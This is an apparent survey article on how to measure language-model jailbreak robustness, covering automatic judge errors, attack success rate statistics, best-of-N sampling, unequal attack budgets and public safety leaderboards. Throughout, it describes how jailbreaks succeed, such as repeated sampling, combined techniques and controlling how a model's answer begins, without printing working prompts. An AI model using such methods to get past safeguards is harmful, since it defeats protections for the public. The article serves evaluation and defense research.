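Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so their study does not show which judge was right. They found a smaller case with human labels, a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automatic judge rated o1 as resisting about 87.5% of the requests and Claude 78.9%, while human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%. The judge underestimated both models' resistance, and most of the apparent difference between them arose because it underestimated Claude's by more.

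Newer judges disagree too. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, reports that two recent judges gave success rates about 30 percentage points apart on two of the models it tested.

### Studies that found better agreement

Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers and got much better results than *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the answers in one set and 95.2% in the other. StrongREJECT agreed with them on 89.5% and 93.0%.

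The second set, JailMeter-Eva, leaves out easy refusals, so they do not explain these results. The sets differed in other ways from the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which kept only answers that one judge had flagged. Most of Mu's judges also ran on a recent 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Together, the studies suggest that judges can work well on some sets of answers and fail on others, so a developer can't rely on a judge's published accuracy when evaluating a new attack.

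The developers of JADES also created the first of Mu's two sets, so the judge and the labels may reflect the same idea of success. This is unlikely to explain JADES's whole lead, because it also did best on the second set, which came from the developers of a competing judge.

Accuracy can mislead when successes are rare. In JailMeter-Eva, 73 of the 330 answers are successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labels every answer a failure is 77.9% accurate. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing scoring methods on this set. One that used Llama Guard had exactly that accuracy and found none of the successes. Another found 98.6% of the successes, but only 23.6% of the answers it flagged were successful jailbreaks.

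A prompted judge's accuracy also depends on the model that runs it. Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT's instructions on GPT-4o-mini, which detected only 25.7% of the successful jailbreaks. Mu ran the same instructions on the same answers with the Qwen model and reported an F1 score of 85.0%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of successful jailbreaks the judge detects, so a score of 85.0% requires recall of at least 74%. The two studies may have differed in other settings, but validating StrongREJECT with one model does not validate it with another.

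Judges also do better on some subjects than on others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognize explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Yet *FinSafetyBench* (2026) reports 93.6% agreement between its judge and three annotators with financial training. Its annotators assessed only whether a reply gave actionable help with financial wrongdoing, which may be easier than judging the quality of advice.

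A judge that misses successes can also change a headline result that depends on a threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard*, which validated its judge with human labels, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in a field such as chemical weapons. If a judge missed 24% of successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 76%, and one that worked 95% of the time would score about 72% and not count as universal.

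### Checking a judge in practice

An attack or defense can change the style of a model's answers, so evaluators need to validate a judge on the answers they intend to score. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new method. A random sample may contain very few successes, so evaluators should preferably check some answers that the judge flagged and some that it did not. *FinSafetyBench* used about 50 of each for every attack.

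The evaluator then has to weight the two groups by their real sizes. Suppose the judge flags 100 out of 1,000 answers. The evaluator reads 50 of the flagged answers and finds that 30 are harmful, then reads 50 of the others and finds two. The estimated number of harmful answers is

$$0.60\times100+0.04\times900=60+36=96.$$

Correcting for precision alone would have given 60. The other 36 are a rough estimate because they depend on just two answers, so an evaluator who finds any misses should read more of the unflagged group.

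Hand checks are useful even when success means that a software agent took a specific action. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) used one judge while building its set of attacks and another for the final scores, and checked samples of both judges' decisions against records of what the agents had done. The judges were right 94% and 98% of the time. In every error, the judge reported a successful attack although the agent had not taken the required action.

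The judge that guides an attack should not also produce the final score. An attack that keeps the answers a judge rates highest will select harmful answers, but also harmless ones that the judge mistakes for harmful. Scoring the results with a different judge removes the errors that only the first one makes. Since judges often share errors, a person should still read the reported successes, preferably several for each goal, before the evaluator publishes the success rate.

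## Comparing two robustness numbers fairly

Two robustness figures can both be accurate and still not show which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Published comparisons have misled readers in several ways:

- The figures come from different threat models. In one comparison of two jailbreaks, only one attacker could change the model's settings and try hundreds of times.
- One side got more attack effort or better tuning. On one Llama model, reasonable ways of setting up the same attack gave success rates from 71% to 85%.
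- A rival defense appears at a figure that others have already refuted. Bunzel, for example, cited a MeanSparse model at 75.28% instead of the 73.10% that remained under a BPDA attack. A new model with 74% would look worse than this one, though the best available figures favor it. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report earlier defenses at their accuracy under the strongest known attack.
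- The more robust system does its ordinary work worse. PIGuard resisted attacks best of four filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) compares attack success rates to survival rates in a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, researchers use those figures to estimate what will happen to future patients. The comparison would be meaningless if one figure measured two-year survival and the other three-year survival, however many patients took part.

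An attack success rate also estimates an underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability using a threat model with three parts: a rule for which answers count as a success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. In practice, evaluators use a judge in place of the rule and a list of test requests in place of the distribution.

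They argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the underlying probabilities would be worth comparing even if the evaluator knew them exactly. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate accurately measures its probability.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat. The developers of Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that samples many answers under different generation settings, reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. They concluded that their method was more effective. But for GCG, they optimized a text for 500 steps and then generated one answer with fixed settings $\phi_0$. For their own method, they generated eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. If $P$ is a request from distribution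 $\mathcal{D}$, $L$ the model, $J$ the judge and $\tau_{500}$ the change that GCG makes to the request, the two rates roughly estimate

$$\alpha_{\text{GCG}}=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J(L(\tau_{500}(P);\phi_0))=1\big],$$

$$\alpha_{\text{GE}}=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\,\max_{k\le 8}\,J(L(P;\phi)_k)=1\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of 49 settings and $k$ indexes the answers under each setting. The second formula assumes that the judge itself picks the best answer, an assumption that made only a modest difference in Chouldechova and colleagues' tests. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

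Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on the best of 392 texts from its 500 steps. They did not run this test, but Beyer and colleagues ran a similar one on the smaller 7B version of the model. They scored GCG's text at every step, and the attack succeeded on 91% of requests within 250 steps. The requests and the judge were different, so this does not show which attack is better, but it suggests that much of the 58-point gap came from how the developers counted successes.

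Measurements can be invalid even when the two probabilities are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large jailbreak study in which models complied with 31% to 52% of the "harmful" requests without any attack. Some of those requests were harmless, such as one asking how the subscription model of adult websites works. Complying would have clearly violated OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities, so the study's high success rate for that category is weak evidence about safety. Comparing categories is also a problem because nobody has checked that the requests in each are equally difficult.

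Judge errors also distort comparisons if they differ between systems. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%.

### One try or a hundred

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Both figures can describe the same system, so comparing one system's per-attempt rate with another's rate over 100 attempts doesn't show which is safer.

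The calculation also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The average for one attempt is still 2%, but further attempts add nothing. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter rule, under which a request counts as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed. This measures how reliable an attack is. The three rules give very different results:

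| | One attempt | Any of 100 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 87% | Almost 0% |
| 2% of requests always succeed | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Real models differ in the same way. As a baseline for its attacks, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* repeated 100 harmful requests without disguising them and counted a request as a success if any answer was harmful:

| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
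|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 11% | 9% |

If every request had been equally likely to succeed, Claude Sonnet 4's 5% attack success rate after five attempts would have grown to about 56% after 80. It reached only 9%, so most of the requests must have had almost no chance of succeeding. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a best-of-80 rate from only the average success rate for one attempt.

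Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences between requests. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the success rate is then approximately

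$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When $\alpha$ is small, many requests have a chance near zero, and the success rate grows slowly. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, one attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average, 100 attempts about 73% and 1,000 about 89%. If every request had the same 9% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

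An evaluator can estimate $\alpha$ from a small test and extrapolate to more attempts. If a share $u$ of requests remains unbroken after $n$ attempts, the predicted share after $N$ attempts is $u\,(n/N)^{\alpha}$. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) The prediction applies only to the attack, model, judge and kind of requests in the test, and it assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

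Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that randomly altering a request did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than a more elaborate attack on the first attempt, but better by the fifteenth.

Repeating an unchanged request can produce what looks like a successful jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged requests to Llama 2, their strictest judge counted none as successes after one answer each, but half after 100 answers each. A rough check by hand gave 42% instead of half. They ran the model at its software's default temperature, which controls how random the output is, rather than one chosen to cause failures.

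Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses to 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded. In an earlier study of that model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. In the *CASCADE* tests on Vicuna, repeating the unmodified request 80 times succeeded more often than any of four attacks that used a language model to write their prompts. A new attack therefore needs to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts and the same generation settings.

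Prompt injections also succeed more often when repeated. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, raised the average success rate of its attacks on agents from 57% to 80% by repeating them, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

### Unequal effort and hidden settings

*Fair ASR* compared 11 jailbreaks at different limits on the number of queries to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five queries (60.5% vs. 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 (96.0% vs. 91.5%). An evaluation that used only one of these limits could therefore have ranked either attack as stronger, depending on the limit chosen.

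Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna when comparing DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, with an attack that keeps rewriting the request. DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with one answer, and the rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25. When both could generate at most five answers, DeepInception's success rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The number of answers may not explain the whole change, because the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one.

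Two attacks can make the same number of queries to the target and still differ in total effort. In *Fair ASR*, ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, 98.7%, and needed an average of only 3.9 queries to the target, but it called its own attacking model many times before each one. Part of its lead may also come from the judge, a version of Llama Guard, since Llama Guard greatly overcounted ReNeLLM's successes in an earlier comparison with human labels.

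The number of settings an evaluator tries can change the result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested variants of PAIR and of an attack that teaches the model a code. In both cases, the best single variant failed on requests that other variants broke. So a study that reports the best variant will give a lower attack success rate than one that counts a request as broken if any variant works, even if both run the same tests.

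Some differences between evaluations are hard to notice. Llama 2 begins each reply with an invisible space token. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps, the success rate was 91% with the token and 63% without it. If an evaluator left the token out, the text would still look normal, but the model would appear more robust.

They also ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests, changing one detail of a reference setup at a time:

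| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat format, strict filter on allowed tokens | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default chat format | 85% |
| Less strict token filter | 78% |
| Characters outside basic English text allowed | 73% |
| Model weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With only 100 requests, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message is too large for that. Token filters also matter, because some attack programs produce sequences that no user could type into a chat window, and successes with those sequences fall outside the threat model.

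Robustness numbers also depend on how the model generates its answers. Most evaluators use greedy decoding, always picking the most likely next token, but chatbots usually choose with some randomness. A model can refuse under greedy decoding and still give harmful answers some of the time in ordinary use. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the generation settings, the average success rate for one answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the success rate for the best of 49 answers rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough for an attacker who tries many times.

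### Differences that may be chance

Most collections of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use only 40 or 50 of them. For an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, so a second system measured at 55% might be no less robust.

A result of zero also leaves room for error. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% for 100 trials gives

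$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03.$$

An evaluator who sees no successes in 100 trials can say, with 95% confidence, only that the attack's success rate is below about 3%. If the rate were 3%, another 100 trials would include at least one success about 95% of the time. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a success. The trials would also have to be spread over many requests, because 100 answers to one request are evidence mainly about that request. The limit applies only to the attack tested, since a better attack might succeed far more often.

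Beyer and colleagues applied a significance test to OpenAI's published comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had concluded that its reasoning models were both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, o1 answered about 232 and Claude about 222, counts that Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. On harmful requests, the difference was significant when an automatic judge assessed the responses ($p\approx0.004$) but not when humans did ($p\approx0.38$). Beyer and colleagues still accept OpenAI's conclusion because of its larger internal tests.

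Their test treats the two models' results as independent, although both models received the same requests. A paired test, which looks only at requests where the models differ, can be more sensitive. If o1 had answered ten requests that Claude refused, and Claude had answered none that o1 refused, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance ($p\approx0.002$). If the split were 25 to 15, the totals would differ by the same amount, but $p$ would be about 0.15. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for each request as well as the totals.

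A confidence interval computed over the requests also doesn't account for variation between runs of the attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so they didn't claim that their differences were statistically significant.

### The price of robustness

A language model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers to report clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) alongside robust accuracy. How much clean accuracy is worth giving up depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do.

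Bunzel's averages for the robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench give a rough idea. They lost 7.59 points of clean accuracy and kept 53.44% accuracy under attack. Suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and that a share $q$ of images are attacks. If all errors are equally costly, the robust model makes fewer of them when

$$53.44\,q>7.59\,(1-q),$$

which means that more than about 12% of images must be attacks. If an error on an attacked image does 100 times as much damage, the robust model is the better choice once about one image in 700 is an attack.

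For language models, the corresponding drawback is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues found that many developers of defenses report only tests of general ability, which may not reveal it. A model can do well on mathematics questions and still refuse to explain how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. *CASCADE* measures how useful a defended model's answers to ordinary instructions are, but this could also miss refusals of requests that merely sound dangerous.

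Testing for over-refusal needs only one answer per request, so evaluators can use large samples. But the requests must be clearly harmless. One published set includes a request for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs, and the developer may have intended the model to refuse it.

Some defenses reject suspicious inputs instead of answering them. They usually give each input a suspicion score and reject it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless inputs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs rejected, with one point for each threshold. The table gives three points on the curves of two invented detectors:

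| Harmless inputs rejected | Attacks caught by detector A | Attacks caught by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 60% |
| 5% | 80% | 70% |
| 20% | 95% | 75% |

Detector B catches more attacks than detector A if the system can reject only 1% of harmless inputs, even though A would look far better if its developers reported 95% and B's reported 60%. The 1% limit is realistic when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, detector A, set to reject 5% of harmless inputs, catches 80 attacks and rejects 4,995 harmless inputs.

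An attacker who knows the threshold will try to stay just below it, so the evaluator must rerun the attack for each point on the curve. Carlini and colleagues point out that some applications can tolerate rejecting adversarial inputs but still need correct answers for merely noisy images.

### Identical attacks or fitted ones

The easiest way to make conditions equal is to run the same attacks on every system. *CASCADE* does this with five attacks, chosen for their success on undefended models, and gives each the same query budget against every defense. The results show which defense best stops those five attacks, but the top-ranked defense could still fail against a slightly modified attack designed to get around it.

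Using the same attack on two models can also make a comparison unfair. Many gradient attacks optimize for a reply that begins with "Sure, here". A model that normally starts its compliant replies differently is harder to push toward that phrase, so it looks more robust than it is. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, which its developers trained against GCG. R2D2 also resists other attacks that target the same kind of opening, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on one. A comparison based on GCG alone would therefore overstate R2D2's robustness.

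Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If developers train a new model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing for that model as for the old one. Conversely, someone comparing toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxic speech but a different test for each language.

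The same reasoning applies to attacks. Evaluators can hold the goals, the threat model, the rule for success and the attack budget constant, and design a separate attack for each defense. Suppose that they do this for defenses X and Y and try both attacks on both defenses, with 100 goals:

| | Attack designed for X | Attack designed for Y | Goals achieved by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense X | 60 | 15 | 65 |
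| Defense Y | 10 | 40 | 45 |

If the evaluators had used only the attack designed for X, Y would have looked six times as robust, while using only the attack designed for Y would have made X look better. The last column counts the worst case for each goal, as in image evaluations. Both defenses faced the same two attacks with the same total budget.

Researchers still disagree about what the budget should include. *Fair ASR* limits queries to the target, because every black-box attack needs them and providers can restrict them, and counts calls to the attacker's own model separately. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's original settings, since a single budget might stop a method from working as its developers intended. It then plots success against the number of tokens used. This is a sensible way to check whether published results are reproducible, but it gives the attacks unequal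 resources. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate. For example, an evaluator could compare how many queries an attack needs to achieve half its goals against each defense. Publishing success rates over a range of budgets allows both comparisons and shows where the ranking changes.

Human effort is harder to equalize than queries. If developers spend a month attacking a rival's defense and an afternoon attacking their own, the comparison can be unfair even if both attacks get 1,000 queries. They could ask one outside team to spend the same time on each defense, or give the same AI agent the code for both and the same computing budget. Neither method guarantees equally good attacks, because the team or agent may be better at attacking one of the defenses. Developers should also report the time spent on each attack and how much its results varied when repeated.

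## Testing deployed systems from outside

An evaluation is easier to trust if other people can repeat it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues asked developers to release their source code and trained model, preferably with a one-line script that runs the whole defense on a given input. A paper rarely has room for every detail of a defense, so the code is its definitive description. The released model should be the one that produced the published results, because a retrained copy may behave differently and some researchers can't afford to train one. If the released model is a different one, as with adversarial logit pairing, re-evaluating it can't settle the original claim.

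Companies that sell access to language models release very little of this.

### Limits on outside testers

An outside tester usually sends text to a model through the company's API and reads the reply. Without the model's weights, the tester can't compute gradients. The company may also filter requests and answers without disclosing it, so the tester often can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked an attack. These limits rule out several checks that evaluators use on image defenses, such as removing one component at a time or planting an adversarial example.

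The company can also change the model or its filters without announcing it. If a second tester gets a lower success rate a month later, one of the testers may have made a mistake, or the company may have fixed the weakness. On RobustBench, by contrast, anyone can download a listed model and rerun the attack.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that testing a system with harmful requests violates developers' usage policies and puts the tester's account at risk. Legal protections for security researchers may not apply. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Their programs for weapons-related jailbreaks require a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has already fixed. A newer Anthropic program for cyberattack jailbreaks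 lets anyone report without such an agreement and publish at a coordinated time. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

Publishing a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon before the company fixes the flaw, whereas publishing an adversarial picture of a handwritten digit harms nobody. Testers therefore often publish success rates and withhold the attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modeled on one that has handled software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected developer and let the researcher describe the work in general terms after a fix. This would make testers and companies more accountable, but readers still couldn't rerun the attack.

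### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that Gleave leads, tested four leading models in July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced attacker on their team put together.

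Each combination went through three rounds in each of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of all 72 requests in the field. FAR.AI called a combination that passed all three rounds a universal jailbreak for that model and field.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
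|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over \$14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over \$14,000, if one exists |

The \$58 and \$278 are the total spent on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and a dozen near-copies of the same trick are little more use than the original. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and continues to 103 only if at least half succeed. With 103 requests, the attacker can usually tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

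$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{n}{W}\cdot R.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the short test, $n$ is the number of combinations, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests. $R$ is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and larger if they resemble each other.

Suppose that an attempt costs \$0.05, 5% of 1,000 combinations pass the short test, ten would pass both tests, and $R$ is 2. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts on each of 200 combinations, which costs \$127.50. Without the short test, the cost would be \$1,030. FAR.AI's figures for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 have a similar gap, with \$102 with the short test and \$719 without it.

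The second estimate of the cost to break each model is \$102 to \$206 for Grok 4.5 and \$307 to \$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that each model broke for under \$300, which for Gemini is true only under the first, simpler method. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest field to break under the first method, at \$24, but the most expensive of its four broken fields under the second. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

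The launch post also says that \$58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". That overstates the result. The \$58 is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What "held" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, "held" means none of the 1,500 combinations passed all three rounds in any field. A jailbreak that worked on 60% of the requests in a field would not count.

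The \$14,000 comes from the same reasoning as the 3% limit after 100 failed trials. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the true share is probably below about 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. FAR.AI describes the resulting \$14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. It is better understood as a lower limit on the average cost, because at a share of 0.3%, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 combinations.

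FAR.AI also reports the same \$14,200 bound for every model and field in which it found no universal jailbreak, with or without the short test. By its own formula, the bound should vary with the model's price and the number of attempts. The bound therefore can't show which of the two stronger models is harder to break.

The larger limitation is that the attacks were static. FAR.AI left out methods that revise an attack after seeing how the target responds, because running them on so many requests would cost too much, but it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. Its success on Grok and Gemini shows that the toolkit and the judge work, but the same toolkit may be poorly suited to the other two models. Five days after the launch post, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

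FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, not as proof that a passing model is secure. This is a reasonable use of a static test because the four models faced the same attacks, and failing a test built from largely public techniques is good evidence of weak safeguards.

Human testers at the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). All four produced a feasible plan for a physical attack in under 12 hours. The testers needed only one plan, not a method that works on most requests, and they used earlier versions of some of the models. The office's summary identifies the platforms only by letter, so it can't be used to compare them.

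### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often a model gives in to a single attempt. For chemical and biological weapons, it covers 54 models and uses jailbreaks of one or several messages. Three models from November had these scores:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
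| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These numbers measure how often an attack succeeds when an attacker picks one from a good collection and tries it once. They can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's results, because a model that fails on 3% of attempts may still have no universal jailbreak. An attacker who needs only one answer can also keep trying. In a December 2026 test of 15 open-weight models by the ranking company Arena, the average success rate of dangerous requests rose from about 15% with one attempt to 28.8% with five, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report.

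Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, which have paid more than \$1 million in prizes since 2024 and draw on far more human creativity than one laboratory could supply. In the November 2026 competition, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. However, contestants adapted their attacks to the models they were attacking, so an attack that Gray Swan reuses on a later model isn't adapted to that model.

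The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but outsiders can't check whether the requests are clearly harmful or whether the judge scores them correctly. Testing a commercial model through its API also sends the items to the developer's servers, so they aren't completely private.

### Common techniques for every model

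A third approach is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

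The combined score is useful to someone choosing a model, but it hides how robust the model is. If the score were an average that counted refusals double, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80%. A model that refused 75% and answered 90% would get the same score, even though it complied with harmful requests two and a half times as often. A reader interested in robustness should look only at the adversarial evaluation.

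That result measures robustness against an attacker who uses familiar methods and doesn't adapt them to the model. Artificial Analysis plans to use more sophisticated techniques in later versions. Four of the five evaluations are public, so outsiders can inspect them more easily than Gray Swan's, but developers can also train on them.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' APIs and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters. Both setups match what an attacker would face, since someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. Its index therefore compares filtered services with unfiltered models, and an open-weight model's low score doesn't show how a company's filtered product built on that model would perform.

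An attacker who runs the model can also interfere with how it generates an answer, and a ranking based on ordinary requests is almost no guide to how well the model resists this. According to 凤凰网科技, Arena's test ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, second safest of 15, with dangerous requests succeeding in 8.4% of runs. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, got harmful help from the same model on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% when they also controlled how its answers began.

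### What each ranking reports

The three rankings differ in the attacker they assume and in how much outsiders can check:

| Ranking | Attacker | Main number | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Has FAR.AI's toolkit and tries fixed combinations | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Method and redacted results; full version on request |
| Gray Swan | Tries one attack once | Chance of a break | Published results; test items are private |
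| Artificial Analysis | Uses common techniques | Mix of refusals and useful answers | Four of the five evaluations |

FAR.AI describes its threat model in the most detail. It lists the weeks of testing, the model versions and the reasoning level for each, so readers know what was tested if a company later changes a model. It gives the unredacted report on request to governments, developers and established security researchers, so some outsiders can check the attacks.

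All three organizations work with the industry they assess. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and it sent companies its unredacted report for factual corrections before publishing. Gray Swan's prompt-injection results include a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan appears to be grading one of its own systems. Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, supported by other model developers and by security companies, including Gray Swan. These partners also helped decide which harms the index covers first.

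Such ties can give evaluators access and expertise, and they don't show that any score is wrong, but readers need to know about them. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, requires a published conflict-of-interest policy. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees.

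### Is cost a good measure?

Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack accounts for real attackers' limited money and time without setting an arbitrary limit on their computation. It can also help a company decide whether a system is robust enough. The company might accept that a jailbreak costs \$100 if the answers are worth \$10 to an attacker, but not if they could help kill people.

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover the price of using the model, but not the work of building the toolkit, the attacker's time or the accounts that a company might close. In the example above, the attacker sends about 2,550 harmful requests, which gives the company many chances to notice. The figures also depend on API prices. If a company halved its price, the estimated cost of a jailbreak would halve too, even though the safeguards had not changed.

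The tester's skill matters even more. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Breaking Gemini would take about two tries on average with random picks from the expert's list, and about 56 with random combinations. The expert had not tailored the list to either model, so a tailored list might do better.

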